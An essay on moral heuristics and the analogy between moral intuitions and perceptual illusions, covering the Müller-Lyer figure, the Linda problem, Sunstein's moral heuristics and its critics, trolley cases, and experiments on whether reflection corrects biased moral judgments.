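# Moral heuristics and moral illusions: the comparison with perceptual illusions, and what a learned value model would absorb

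## Heuristics, visual illusions and the claim that moral judgment has illusions too

A moral illusion is a mistaken moral judgment that still seems right to a person who has recognised the mistake. Philosophers and psychologists took the term from the study of vision, where the usual example is the Müller-Lyer figure, published by the German psychiatrist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer in 1889. It consists of two horizontal lines of equal length. One has arrowheads at its ends, like a double-headed arrow, and the other has short strokes that splay outwards. The line with the splayed strokes looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both lines and found them equal.

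Researchers still dispute why the figure has this effect, and the Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer* gives three main explanations. One is that the visual system treats the strokes as signs of depth. It registers the line with splayed ends as farther away and enlarges it, because a distant object must be larger than a near one to fill the same space in the eye. If that is right, the illusion comes from a correction that works well among real rooms and buildings but causes an error on a flat drawing. Another explanation attributes the effect to the overall length of the shape, including the strokes, and the third attributes it to the distance between the tips of the strokes.

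### Shortcuts in judgment

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced their work on errors of thinking with another fact about sight. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, because the more distant objects in any one scene do look more blurred. But people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. A heuristic is a shortcut of this kind, which replaces a hard question (how far?) with an easier one (how sharp?).

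Their most famous demonstration concerns an imaginary woman called Linda. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her present life by probability. Most of the statements, which Rapaport (2007) reproduces in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, were filler, such as that Linda sells insurance or that she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes. The two that mattered were that Linda is a bank teller, and that Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. A large majority ranked the longer statement as more probable. In a version that offered only those two statements, 85 percent did so, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010).

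That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 20 out of a thousand women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 20 can be feminist bank tellers. In general, the probability of A and B together cannot exceed the probability of A alone. *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (Voorhoeve, 2009), an interview with Kahneman, gives his explanation of the error. Respondents were asked about probability but answered by resemblance, which comes to mind more easily, and Linda as described resembles a feminist bank teller far more than a plain bank teller. Psychologists call replacing one quality with another in this way attribute substitution, and Kahneman came to regard it as the way heuristics work in general.

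Critics have objected that many respondents take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case their ranking breaks no rule. Also, far fewer people err when the question is about numbers of women rather than probabilities. Both points bear on how many people really commit the fallacy, but someone who understands the question can still feel drawn to the wrong answer. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew which statement was more probable, yet "a little homunculus in my head" (a tiny imaginary man) kept leaping about and protesting that the woman described had to be more than a bank teller. The rule of probability corrected Gould's belief but didn't change how the description struck him, just as a ruler doesn't change how a visual illusion looks.

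Kahneman explains such divided reactions by distinguishing fast from slow thinking, which psychologists often call System 1 and System 2. Fast thinking produces intuitions, which are judgments that come to mind quickly and without conscious reasoning. They come unbidden, "like percepts", as Kahneman told Voorhoeve, and are hard to control or change. Slow, reflective thinking proceeds step by step, takes effort, and can overrule an intuition or accept it. Philosophers often use "intuition" for a judgment about a case that has already survived some reflection, so a psychologist and a philosopher who argue about whether to trust intuitions may mean different things by the word.

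The errors in these examples also tend to go in one direction. If a thousand people estimate the lengths of Müller-Lyer's two lines by eye, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and averaging will remove most of this scatter. It will not remove the apparent difference between the lines, because nearly everyone errs the same way. Error that varies randomly between people or occasions is called noise, while a heuristic that many people share produces bias, which is error in the same direction in most people.

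### Moral heuristics

In 2005 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people make many moral judgments by shortcuts too. Much of everyday morality consists of simple rules: do not lie, do not steal, keep your promises, do not pull out of a long-standing commitment at the last minute. Each has good reasons behind it that apply in most situations. When they plainly do not, as when a lie would save a life or the person with the commitment has a child in hospital, nearly everyone sets the rule aside. Sunstein was interested in the less obvious cases, where people treat a sound generalisation as a freestanding principle and apply it even though the reason for it is missing. The rule then feels self-evident, and anyone who declines to apply it looks callous or obtuse. A moral heuristic, in this sense, is a simple moral rule that works in most cases but that people also apply where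 its reason no longer holds.

One of Sunstein's examples is the trade in pollution permits, in which a government caps emissions and lets firms buy and sell the right to emit. If the market works well, this achieves the reduction at the lowest cost. Many people find it immoral, and Sunstein suggested that they are applying the rule that nobody may do wrong for a fee. The rule is obviously sound for assault, because no amount of assault is acceptable. But some pollution is acceptable as long as people want power stations and cars, so Sunstein argued that the objection applies a rule about crimes to something that is not in itself a crime.

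The philosopher Michael Sandel, whom Sunstein was criticizing, had given a reason for objecting to permit trading. He argued that a fine expresses the community's condemnation of the act, whereas a fee makes pollution one more business expense, like wages or rent. A person can hold that view after long thought, without using a shortcut. The example therefore illustrates what a moral heuristic would look like better than it proves that opponents of permit trading are using one.

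Sunstein conceded that morality offers few tests as clear as the Linda problem, where people who answer wrongly break a rule of probability that they themselves accept. He also did not want people to give up their moral rules. Someone who judges each lie on its merits will be tempted to decide in their own favour, and may well go wrong more often than someone who never lies.

### How the comparison with illusions developed

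The comparison between moral and perceptual error is older than the psychology of heuristics. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. Scientists discard some perceptions as illusory, and Ross expected moral philosophers to do the same with some convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) quotes his condition that a conviction should be discarded only when it conflicts with others "which stand better the test of reflection", not merely because it fails to fit a theory. Ross also thought that some of the strongest feelings of repulsion might be relics of forgotten totems and fetishes, so he did not treat the strength of a feeling as a guarantee that it was right.

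Ross's test is much like the procedure that the American philosopher John Rawls later made standard. A person works back and forth between judgments about particular cases and general principles, revising whichever seems weaker, until the two fit together. Rawls called the end state reflective equilibrium. Any judgment can be revised, however firm it feels. Kahneman doubted that everyone who tried this would reach the same equilibrium.

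Much of the later discussion uses two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Most people think this is impermissible.

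Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, built more elaborate versions. In one of them, an empty trolley is heading for six people, and the agent has four options: do nothing; turn the trolley onto a line where it will kill three; steer a second, lighter trolley with two people trapped aboard into its path; or use a remote control to start the roller skates of a heavy man near the track, so that he rolls in front of the trolley and is the only one to die. The agent sends in the skater, and most of the people Unger asked approved. Unger then removed the two middle options. The agent still sends in the skater to save the six, but most people called this terribly wrong. Yet people who considered both versions side by side said that the agent's conduct was morally equivalent.

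Unger found that his own reactions kept swinging in this way "time after time", and he compared the experience to seeing a moderately effective optical illusion. He attributed part of this to what he called protophysics, crude ideas about motion that have no moral weight, such as the idea that it is worse to move a person into a dangerous object than to move the object into the person. In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, Peter Singer considered Unger's book the most serious challenge yet to testing moral theories against intuitions.

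This evidence is limited because Unger reported what "most" people said about these two cases, without figures, and many of the people were his students, though he did vary the order in which they met the cases. A harder problem is that contradictory reactions show that something has gone wrong but not where, so the pair of reactions alone fits two opposite explanations. Unger believed that the extra options free people from distorting influences and let them see that sending in the skater is right. He considered and rejected the opposite hypothesis, that the extra options disorient people until they approve of a killing they ought to condemn.

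Sam Harris brought the comparison to a wider public in *The End of Faith* (2004), with a far more inflammatory example. People condemn the torture of a suspected terrorist more strongly than they condemn bombing that kills bystanders. Harris called this difference an ethical illusion. In a passage that Bruers (2015) quotes in *Op zoek naar morele illusies* ("Looking for Moral Illusions"), he compared it to the full moon, which looks larger near the horizon than overhead. Harris (2011), in *Why I’d Rather Not Speak About Torture*, regretted having made the argument in public and wanted torture to stay illegal, but still held that the bombing is worse. One objection is that a torturer intends harm while a bomber only risks it. Harris replied that those who order an air strike often know that innocent people are in the building. A critic can answer that knowing someone will die is still different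 from aiming at their death. Measurement can't settle this disagreement the way it settles the question of the moon's size, because the two sides disagree about what to measure.

The phrase "moral illusions" had reached newspapers by 2008, when the psychologist Steven Pinker used it in The New York Times and compared these illusions to the bending lines on cereal boxes that fool the eye. Bruers later tried to define the term precisely, as a persistent moral intuition that conflicts with a coherent system of other intuitions and principles, and illustrated the definition by comparing the Müller-Lyer figure with a pair of trolley cases.

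### What the comparison claims

Someone who calls a judgment a moral illusion claims that it is mistaken, that the mistake is systematic and shared, and that the mistake persists in people who know about it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

People can use a ruler to correct a mistake about length. Bruers points out that this relies on an unproven assumption that the ruler keeps its length when someone slides it from one line to the other. Everyone accepts that assumption, but it is much less clear what could provide a similar check on a moral judgment.

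A shared mistake need not be universal. Some studies from the 1960s onwards suggested that people who live among few straight edges and right angles are less susceptible to the Müller-Lyer figure, though researchers still dispute this. The claim that moral judgment has illusions requires only that most people in a group err in the same direction, so that surveying more of them does not correct the error. This matters when training a model on human moral judgments, because if most of the people who supply the judgments make the same mistake, it looks the same in the data as something they value.

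An illusion differs from an ordinary bias in that it persists after people recognize the error. Kahneman described to Voorhoeve an experiment in which the psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland asked people to set compensation for a man shot in the arm during a robbery at a grocery store. Some read that it was the man's regular store, others that he had gone there only because his usual one was closed. The second story is more poignant, and its median award was $100,000 higher. People do not regard poignancy as a good reason for paying more, so the difference is a systematic error by their own standards. But Kahneman expected it to disappear for anyone who saw the two versions together, which would make it an ordinary bias.

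McGinn's *Moral Seeming* describes the opposite kind of case. A person raised to think it wrong to have sex before marriage, or to eat certain foods on certain days, may abandon the belief and find that the act still seems wrong. McGinn suggests that moral feeling may be "encapsulated", meaning that a person's beliefs don't change it, just as they don't change how the two lines look. Kahneman put his own reaction to the footbridge case in this category. He could find no sensible rule behind it, but pushing the man remained deeply repugnant to him. Philosophers still dispute whether there is such a rule, and his lasting repugnance doesn't show that he was right that there is none, because a correct judgment would survive an argument against it just as well.

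## How a moral judgment can be shown to be mistaken

The most serious objection to the comparison with visual illusions is that we have no independent way to check a moral judgment, as we can check the length of a line with a ruler. Someone who calls a moral judgment an illusion may only be expressing disagreement with it.

McGinn lists homosexual sex, masturbation and atheism among the things that may seem wrong to a person but are not. Readers who share his views will accept these as illusions, but a reader who thinks atheism is wrong will answer that it seems wrong because it is, and the comparison with the two lines gives that reader no reason to reconsider.

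Sunstein published his account of moral heuristics with two dozen short commentaries, and many of the commentators pressed this point. The legal scholar Edward Stein described a radical version of it, though he did not accept it. Suppose researchers told people jokes, asked which ones were funny, and concluded that people have a poor sense of humour. That conclusion would be suspect, because what people find funny may be all there is to being funny. If moral standards depend on human capacities in the same way, people in general cannot be systematically mistaken about them. Sunstein replied that people use shortcuts that mislead them even about humour. It is often funny when someone slips on a banana peel, but not when the person has Down's syndrome.

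His reply relies only on people's considered reactions to correct their first ones, so it doesn't need a full theory of humour. Evidence of moral error can start just as modestly, from what the person making the judgment already accepts.

### Different answers to the same facts

A contradiction is the least demanding evidence that a moral judgment is mistaken. Sunstein imagined two companies. Company A knows that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers. Company B knows that its product gives each of its ten million customers a one-in-a-million risk of death. Either could have removed the danger for $100 million. Sunstein predicted, without data, that people would punish Company A more severely, even though Company B's product would also be expected to kill ten people.

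If someone did give different answers, at least one of them would be wrong. Showing this requires no moral theory, only the assumption that what a company deserves depends on what it did and knew, not on how its conduct is described. But, as with Unger's trolley cases, we can't tell from the contradiction alone which answer is wrong. People may be too hard on Company A because the word "kill" makes them picture victims, or too easy on Company B because one in a million sounds negligible. Both answers could also be wrong. The same limit applies to the best-known experiment of this kind, in which people's choice between two programmes against a disease changes depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost.

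The two descriptions must also present the same facts. If the deaths from Company B's product are independent, there is a chance of about one in 22,000 that nobody will die. Most people would ignore such a small difference, but someone who thinks the certainty of deaths matters morally can deny that the cases are identical. The psychologist Jonathan Baron made the general point that a definition of consistency often presumes a theory of how people ought to judge.

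The legal scholar Matthew Adler suggested that even contradictory answers might be defensible. Some philosophers hold that the right rules are those that work best when people follow them. Reacting more strongly to losses than to equal gains saves people from having to think each case through, so if the habit seldom misleads them, the best rules might include it. Sunstein answered that people can surely do better than rely on a distinction that anyone can manipulate by rewording. Adler's defence is also weakest for someone who has both descriptions side by side, because that person has already done most of the thinking the habit was supposed to save.

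### Influences that people reject

A judgment can also respond to something that the person making it regards as irrelevant, as with Miller and McFarland's robbery victim. Miller and McFarland started from the theory that people react more strongly to a misfortune when they can easily imagine it not happening. Miller et al. (2010) describe this as "if only" thinking, in which people feel more regret or sympathy the more easily they can complete the thought. It is easy to think "if only his usual shop had been open", so people feel sorrier for the man whose usual shop was closed than for the regular customer. When asked how much money he should receive, they answer partly by how sorry they feel, which is attribute substitution.

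The two robberies, unlike the two companies, differ in their facts, so the awards do not contradict each other. They show an error only if the choice of shop should make no difference to the award. Kahneman believed that people accept this premise, but someone could reject it. The man who broke his routine may torment himself with the thought of the closed shop, and a juror who wanted to compensate him for that could give the larger award without making a mistake. Even people who accept the premise learn only that the gap between the awards is unjustified, since the right sum could be either award or neither.

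Other experiments give the finding mixed support. Miller and McFarland also varied how physically close a victim had come to a better outcome, and again people recommended more compensation when the better outcome was easier to imagine. *A Tale of 2 Curries* describes two studies in which people awarded more to an accident victim when the circumstances beforehand were exceptional rather than routine. They also judged those responsible for the accident more negligent, which the victim's extra suffering could not explain. But researchers who later repeated the robbery experiment found no significant difference in compensation, although they reproduced two related findings about regret. The $100,000 difference that Kahneman reported is therefore poor evidence for the size of the effect, or for its existence in this case.

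The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann proposed that researchers who want to call a moral judgment an error should look for influences on it that people themselves consider irrational. In one study they described, participants blamed a murderer less if he tripped while attacking his victim and stabbed him by accident than if he carried out the same plan as intended. When the researchers asked for their most rational response, participants blamed both murderers equally.

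By this standard, the same judgment can be an error in one person and not in another. Pizarro and Uhlmann cited a study of managers who judged an employee for failing to post a package on time. Both liberal and conservative managers were harsher when the delay had severe consequences. The liberals considered this a mistake, and reduced the punishment when the researchers asked them to consider how they would have reacted if the consequences had been mild. The conservatives thought it proper to punish according to results.

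Pizarro and Uhlmann also doubted that psychologists need a moral standard at all. They found it interesting to learn when people stick to a principle despite its consequences, whether or not those people are wrong to do so. They feared that researchers would argue about standards and neglect the data, and they thought something similar had happened with Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist of moral development whose commitment to a particular theory of justice led him to place some people at a "lower stage" of moral reasoning.

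Sunstein objected that if a judgment counts as an error only when the person who made it is willing to disown it, the most stubborn errors will not be counted. He was right that being confident in a judgment does not prove it correct, but his objection does not provide another way to find those errors. Although psychologists can explain what influences people's judgments without saying whether they are correct, anyone who calls some of those judgments illusions has to defend a standard of correctness.

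### Judgments that defeat their own purpose

Sometimes a moral judgment can be tested against the person's own goal. Baron argued that if people want policies with the best consequences, they should correct the intuitions that lead them to worse ones. If pollution permits achieve a given reduction at the lowest cost, opposing them is self-defeating for someone who only wants the most reduction for the money. In an experiment on airbags, most people preferred a higher overall risk of death to a small risk that the airbag itself would kill them, a preference that conflicts with the goal of staying alive.

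This kind of argument requires knowing what works and what the person is trying to achieve. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argued that the person's aim is much harder to establish in ethics than elsewhere. People who estimate how many words in four pages of a novel have "n" as their second-to-last letter want the correct number, and any shortcut they use is plainly a means to it. But someone who says that a company should never knowingly make a product that will kill ten people may be stating a rule of thumb for saving lives, or a principle that matters in its own right.

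Fried's example was a child who falls down a well. With the whole world watching, a country spends millions on the rescue and puts the rescuers in danger. Nearly all its citizens would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. These choices make no sense together if the aim is to save lives. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard had suggested that it may be dehumanising to stand idly by when an expensive effort has a substantial chance of saving someone. People who agree with him want both to save as many lives as they can and to avoid standing by, and the rescue puts the second aim ahead of the first.

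Fried proposed that an intuition should count as a principle only if people still hold it as an end in itself after scrutinizing it hard alongside their other principles. She admitted that this test might seem too lenient to expose any familiar intuition as a mere shortcut. Sunstein cited research in which people treated supposedly absolute values as less absolute once trade-offs were pointed out to them. This suggests that people sometimes overstate their commitments, but it does not settle whether a person who has seen the trade-off and still holds firm is mistaken.

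### Conflict with a moral theory

The most ambitious way to show that a moral judgment is mistaken is to derive the opposite judgment from a general theory. The nineteenth-century utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, and that the rules of everyday morality are rough guides to finding that action. On this view, a rule gives the wrong answer whenever following it reduces total welfare.

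Sunstein thought that any such theory was too contentious to serve as a standard, because its opponents can reply that maximising welfare is itself a shortcut that is usually sound but can produce serious wrongs. It is far from clear, for instance, that a larger gain to many people at the top justifies a moderate loss of welfare to people at the bottom.

Baron objected that disagreement alone is no reason to give up a theory, and he offered an explanation for this particular doubt. An extra hundred dollars usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so it makes sense to favour the poor when distributing money. In an experiment, Baron and a colleague asked people to judge distributions of utility, a measure of how much a good is worth to the person who receives it. Participants discounted gains to the better off just as much as they had with ordinary goods. Utility already accounts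 for money mattering less to the rich, so Baron concluded that participants were making the same correction twice.

Some people in the experiment may well have been confused. But a person can hold, without confusion, that adding welfare to a miserable life matters more than adding the same amount to a happy one. That is a moral disagreement with utilitarianism, and the experiment does not resolve it.

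Sunstein looked for a standard that people with different moral theories could share. He proposed weak consequentialism, the view that a law's social consequences count, other things being equal, in deciding what the law ought to be. Someone can accept this without being a utilitarian. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Sunstein allowed rights violations to count among the consequences, and to count heavily. He did not claim that this would settle everything or make moral errors as easy to demonstrate as the error about Linda.

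Adler found the proposal ambiguous. It may mean only that consequences count for something, perhaps just as a tie-breaker between otherwise equally good options. Few would deny that, but then most of Sunstein's examples involve no mistake, because people can always say that a more important consideration outweighed the consequences. Or it may mean that consequences often override other considerations. Then the examples do involve mistakes, but only for people who accept this much more controversial view. Adler advised accepting the controversy, because officials have to act on some moral theory, or on a distribution of probabilities over several, and disagreement from others does not show that they are wrong.

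Sunstein conceded that Adler might be right, and that many of the examples fail if weak consequentialism is very weak. He relied instead on a hunch that most people could be persuaded, on reflection, that their intuitions had misfired by their own standards. He did not test this prediction. Another commentator, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, had interviewed several hundred people about violations of taboos and had never seen anyone give up an intuition in this way.

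John Mikhail, a legal scholar who compares moral judgment to the human capacity for language, objected that Sunstein had a theory of performance errors "without a corresponding theory of moral competence". Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, which includes slips of the tongue. A linguist cannot tell which utterances are slips without some account of the grammar. Mikhail thought weak consequentialism was too vague to provide a comparable account of morality. A judgment that looks like an error may follow a rule that researchers have not yet identified. People who distinguish between the trolley cases, for example, may be separating harm used as a means from harm that is a foreseen side effect, a distinction that also appears in the law of armed conflict.

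Sunstein replied that even if people do apply such a rule, that is no reason to trust their reactions to strange dilemmas they never meet in ordinary life. He was right that a widespread rule can still be a bad one. But given Mikhail's objection, a conflict with weak consequentialism is not enough to show that a judgment is a slip. The objection has less force against contradictory answers to the same facts, because a listener can notice that a speaker has contradicted himself without knowing the grammar of the language.

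### Coherence in place of a ruler

Adler also observed that Sunstein's account rests on the contested view that moral judgments can be true or false, since Sunstein had written that he needed a measure of "moral truth". Noncognitivists reject this view and hold that moral judgments express feelings or commitments. Adler sided with Sunstein, but he thought a noncognitivist could also make sense of moral heuristics by comparing what people focus on in a quick judgment with what they would focus on after full reflection. Sunstein agreed that recognising moral errors does not require controversial claims about moral truth.

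Bruers tries to do without moral facts. He first explains how people know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, without assuming that anyone has direct access to their real lengths. His method is meant to work even in a virtual reality where the lines are only impressions.

He starts from three convictions:

- The two lines differ in length.
- A ruler keeps its length when someone moves it. He calls this translation invariance.
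- Surrounding lines do not change the length of a line. He calls this context independence.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines with different arrowheads look unequal in length. This impression conflicts with two assumptions about length. The first is translation invariance, which says that moving an object does not change its length. A ruler held against one line and then moved to the other fits both, so if the ruler has kept its length, the lines must be equal. The second is context independence, which says that a line's length does not depend on what surrounds it. The lines look equal when the arrowheads are covered, so if the arrowheads make no difference to length, the lines were equal all along. The two assumptions lead separately to the same conclusion, and only the impression of unequal length contradicts it.

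A stubborn observer could keep the impression and abandon the principles, since mathematicians have constructed geometries in which translation invariance fails. But the observer would have to explain why arrowheads affect length and other shapes do not, why strokes in one direction shorten a line and strokes in the other lengthen it, and what happens as the angle between the strokes gradually widens. Nearly everyone would rather discard the impression. Bruers also supports discarding it on the grounds that the illusion can be explained by depth perception and that some peoples are less susceptible to it, though the evidence for the second claim is disputed.

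Bruers then applies the procedure to discrimination. A person may have the intuition that members of his own group have a higher moral status than outsiders. Group membership corresponds to the arrowheads, and Bruers argues that it is just as arbitrary. A Benedictine monk is also a Catholic, a Christian, a member of the Abrahamic religions and a religious believer. Someone who favours Christians over Muslims has to explain why the line should fall at that level of the hierarchy, and why Christians should be the favoured group within it. Instead of moving a ruler, one imagines being in another person's position, where well-being matters just as much to the person who has it. Bruers accepts some kinds of partiality. A parent who saves her own child from a burning house is not discriminating, as long as she would accept another parent's decision to do the same for his.

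Most readers already accept the argument's conclusion about racial and religious discrimination. Bruers believes that the argument also applies to species. He says he is as much an ape as a human being, so he sees no better reason to draw the moral line around humans than around apes. A rival principle is that every human being has equal standing regardless of ability. Someone can hold that this protects infants and people with severe mental disabilities better than any test of mental capacity. Bruers answers that species have no hidden essence and that people are prone to imagine one. But the rival principle needs no hidden essence, only the claim that being human matters morally, which is the claim in dispute.

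To use this procedure, people must first decide which parts of the context are irrelevant. Everyone agrees that the arrowheads are irrelevant to the length of the lines, but people often disagree about what is irrelevant in ethics. Bruers acknowledges that his argument about the trolley cases depends on a strong intuition about what is morally irrelevant. People can therefore end up with two coherent systems, and those who hold one can dismiss the judgments supporting the other as illusions. Some consequentialists reject the right not to be used as a mere means because people approve of sacrificing one person in certain trolley cases, whereas Bruers suggests that the approval may be the illusion and the right may stand.

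Stein thought that arguments from outside ethics could help decide between such systems. For example, a standard objection to utilitarianism is that it weighs one person's loss against another's gain as if the boundary between them did not matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is less important than people suppose, which weakens the objection if he is right. Singer was less impressed by this wider form of reflective equilibrium, pointing out that once it can include any grounds for rejecting intuitions, it can include grounds for rejecting all of them. Fried worried that demanding coherence favours theories that measure everything by welfare, because rights and duties of different kinds are harder to fit together. Sunstein replied that Rawls, the method's best-known advocate, was a leading critic of utilitarianism.

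If two systems remain after all this, coherence gives no reason to call a judgment mistaken when it conflicts with only one of them. The case against a judgment is much stronger when it conflicts with both, even though the systems' defenders may never agree on why it is wrong.

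## Whether moral errors persist once they are recognised

Whether moral errors persist once they are recognised is a psychological question that experiments could in principle answer. Moral errors might be like a mistake in adding up a bill, where the wrong total stops looking right once the person has checked it, or like the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines go on looking unequal however often the viewer measures them.

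### Encapsulation and persistence

McGinn borrowed the term "encapsulated", which he suggested may apply to moral feeling, from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. In the 1980s Fodor used the Müller-Lyer figure to argue that the mind contains specialised systems, such as vision, that work largely in isolation. He called these systems informationally encapsulated because they can use only a limited range of information and cannot draw on the rest of what the person knows or believes. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made much the same claim, using the term "cognitive impenetrability" for the consequence of encapsulation, which is that a person's beliefs do not change the system's output.

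An encapsulated impression can still change for other reasons. Covering the arrowheads works on the Müller-Lyer lines because it alters what reaches the eye.

People who call an error persistent may mean that the wrong answer still seems right, that the person still gives it, or only that the error survives a first correction, even if it later fades with training. The Müller-Lyer figure shows only that a wrong answer can go on seeming right. Kahneman, quoted in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025), advised people to learn to mistrust their impressions of lines with fins attached. He wrote that those who do so will never be fooled again but will still see one line as longer.

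Upbringing might also affect the illusion. In the 1960s the psychologist Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures and found that Europeans and Americans were more susceptible than most others. They could barely detect the effect in some groups, including San foragers in southern Africa. Segall thought this was because people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see angled lines as corners. Joseph Henrich and colleagues later used this as a leading example in arguing that psychology relies too heavily on Western participants, and described the illusion as a by-product of culture.

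Amir and Firestone consider that almost certainly false. In one experiment they review, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal but had Müller-Lyer's strokes attached, the fish chose the one that looks longer to people. Pigeons, horses and lizards are also susceptible, as are people born blind who later gained their sight. The cross-cultural evidence is also more mixed than textbooks suggest. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest-dwelling peoples in India experienced the illusion more strongly than English participants did. The animal experiments are strong evidence that carpentry or Western culture doesn't create the illusion, but weaker evidence that surroundings don't affect its strength.

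Fodor's argument would hold even if Segall were right. Encapsulation rules out only the influence of present beliefs, so it is compatible with an influence that takes a whole childhood to work. A moral intuition could likewise be a product of upbringing and still be encapsulated in the adult.

### Kahneman's three kinds of intuition

Kahneman sorted moral intuitions by whether they suggest a sensible rule and whether they give way to one. He thought the judgment that one may divert the trolley onto the side track does suggest a sensible rule. The intuition that the man whose usual shop was closed should receive a larger award does not, and people easily abandon it when it conflicts with such a rule. In Kahneman's opinion, the intuition against pushing the man off the footbridge does not suggest a sensible rule either, but people do not give it up.

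Kahneman also told Voorhoeve that he thought training could correct one intuition. In a Canadian survey, people were offended that car insurers charge more to drivers who live where accidents are common. They felt that premiums should depend only on how a person drives. But they also accepted that premiums should reflect the probability of an accident, and they could see that the neighbourhood affects it. Kahneman gave no figures, and he was predicting the effect of training, not reporting a trial.

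The robbery award and the complaint about insurance are not persistent enough to resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion, and the side-track judgment may be correct. Only the footbridge intuition is persistent enough, but it may not be a mistake. Like Mikhail, Voorhoeve thought that people might be responding to the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. He guessed that people would still object if the agent pulled a lever to drop the man through a trapdoor, without touching him.

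Voorhoeve suggested to Kahneman that if he saw no justification for his intuition against pushing the man off the footbridge, he should resolve to overcome his repugnance and push. Kahneman was not persuaded. To him, the theory that one should always pursue the greater good was "just a story", and a weaker guide than his reaction to the case. Someone who trusts how long two lines look more than a ruler's measurement of them has not recognised an illusion. Likewise, even the footbridge intuition did not clearly qualify as an illusion in Kahneman's case.

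### What reflection changes

Most experiments in this area record people's answers, which are easier to measure than how a case seems to them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, all of whom ought to be hard to mislead. Each participant rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was the switch case. In the other, the agent either pushed a man in front of the runaway vehicle or dropped him there with a lever, much as in Voorhoeve's variation.

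Pushing received an average rating of 5.3, the trapdoor 4.5 and the switch 3.7. People objected to the trapdoor more than to the switch, as Voorhoeve had guessed, but they objected to pushing most, so physical contact also made a difference, as Kahneman believed. The order of the cases also affected the ratings. The switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When the switch came first, 24 percent of participants rated it the same as pushing, compared with 45 percent when pushing came first.

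Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options mentioned lives saved, 32 percent of the philosophers took the gamble, but 79 percent did when equivalent options mentioned deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 percent.

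Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of the participants wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. They asked this group to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. This group took about twice as long over the trolley cases and was less likely to rate the two alike, but order and wording influenced its answers as much as those of the other participants. Training in philosophy, familiarity with the cases, expertise on the issues in question, and a stable prior opinion also made no detectable difference to these effects, although the comparisons among philosophers rest on smaller numbers.

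Some of these answers might be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first description than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect on each participant's answers about the first and second disasters. Instead, answers about the second moved towards those that people usually give to the opposite wording, as if the first description still influenced them. Experts would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

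The experiment gives strong evidence that people who know about a bias in general can still fall for it. It does not show whether the error persists once they recognise it, because no participant saw the same disaster described both ways or learned how they would have answered if the trolley cases had come in the other order. These philosophers were like people who have heard of the Müller-Lyer illusion but don't notice that they are looking at one. An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggested that the order of cases also affected which general principles philosophers went on to accept. If so, principles would be a poor means of correcting intuitions. The later experiment did not reproduce that effect for the principle involved, the doctrine that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

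A larger body of research has tested whether reflection makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for several. The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed that fast thinking tends to produce refusal and slow thinking approval. Researchers have hindered slow thinking by making people memorise patterns of dots while they judge, tiring or stressing them beforehand, or setting a time limit. They have encouraged it by telling people to think carefully, giving them puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, or making them wait.

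Across 68 studies with 14,003 participants, including Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, the average shift was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Small studies with contrary results also seem to be missing from the published literature, and one standard correction for this changes the average to −0.02. These results give little support to the idea that people make quick moral errors they would correct if they had time to think, though the results varied a good deal between studies, so reflection may still change some people's minds.

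More time to think does little if people spend it looking for reasons to keep the answer they already have. Corral and Rutchick (2023) therefore ran four experiments, with about 3,600 participants in total, in which some people were given eight or nine arguments against the usual answer to a trolley case and asked to tick the ones they were considering. In all four experiments, people who read the arguments in the switch case rated diverting the trolley as less permissible than people who read none. In the footbridge case, the arguments made a reliable difference in only one experiment. A two-minute wait had no effect by itself, but in the switch case, waiting after reading the arguments strengthened their effect.

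Corral and Rutchick suggest that judgments about the footbridge case are harder to change by argument because the case provokes a stronger intuition. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the strength of the intuition separately from the other differences between the two cases, and the arguments for pushing a man to his death may have been less convincing. The arguments also opposed the majority's answer, so some readers already agreed with them. The judgment that did change was the one Kahneman thought had a sensible rule behind it, so a change in response to argument is not a sign that the original judgment was mistaken.

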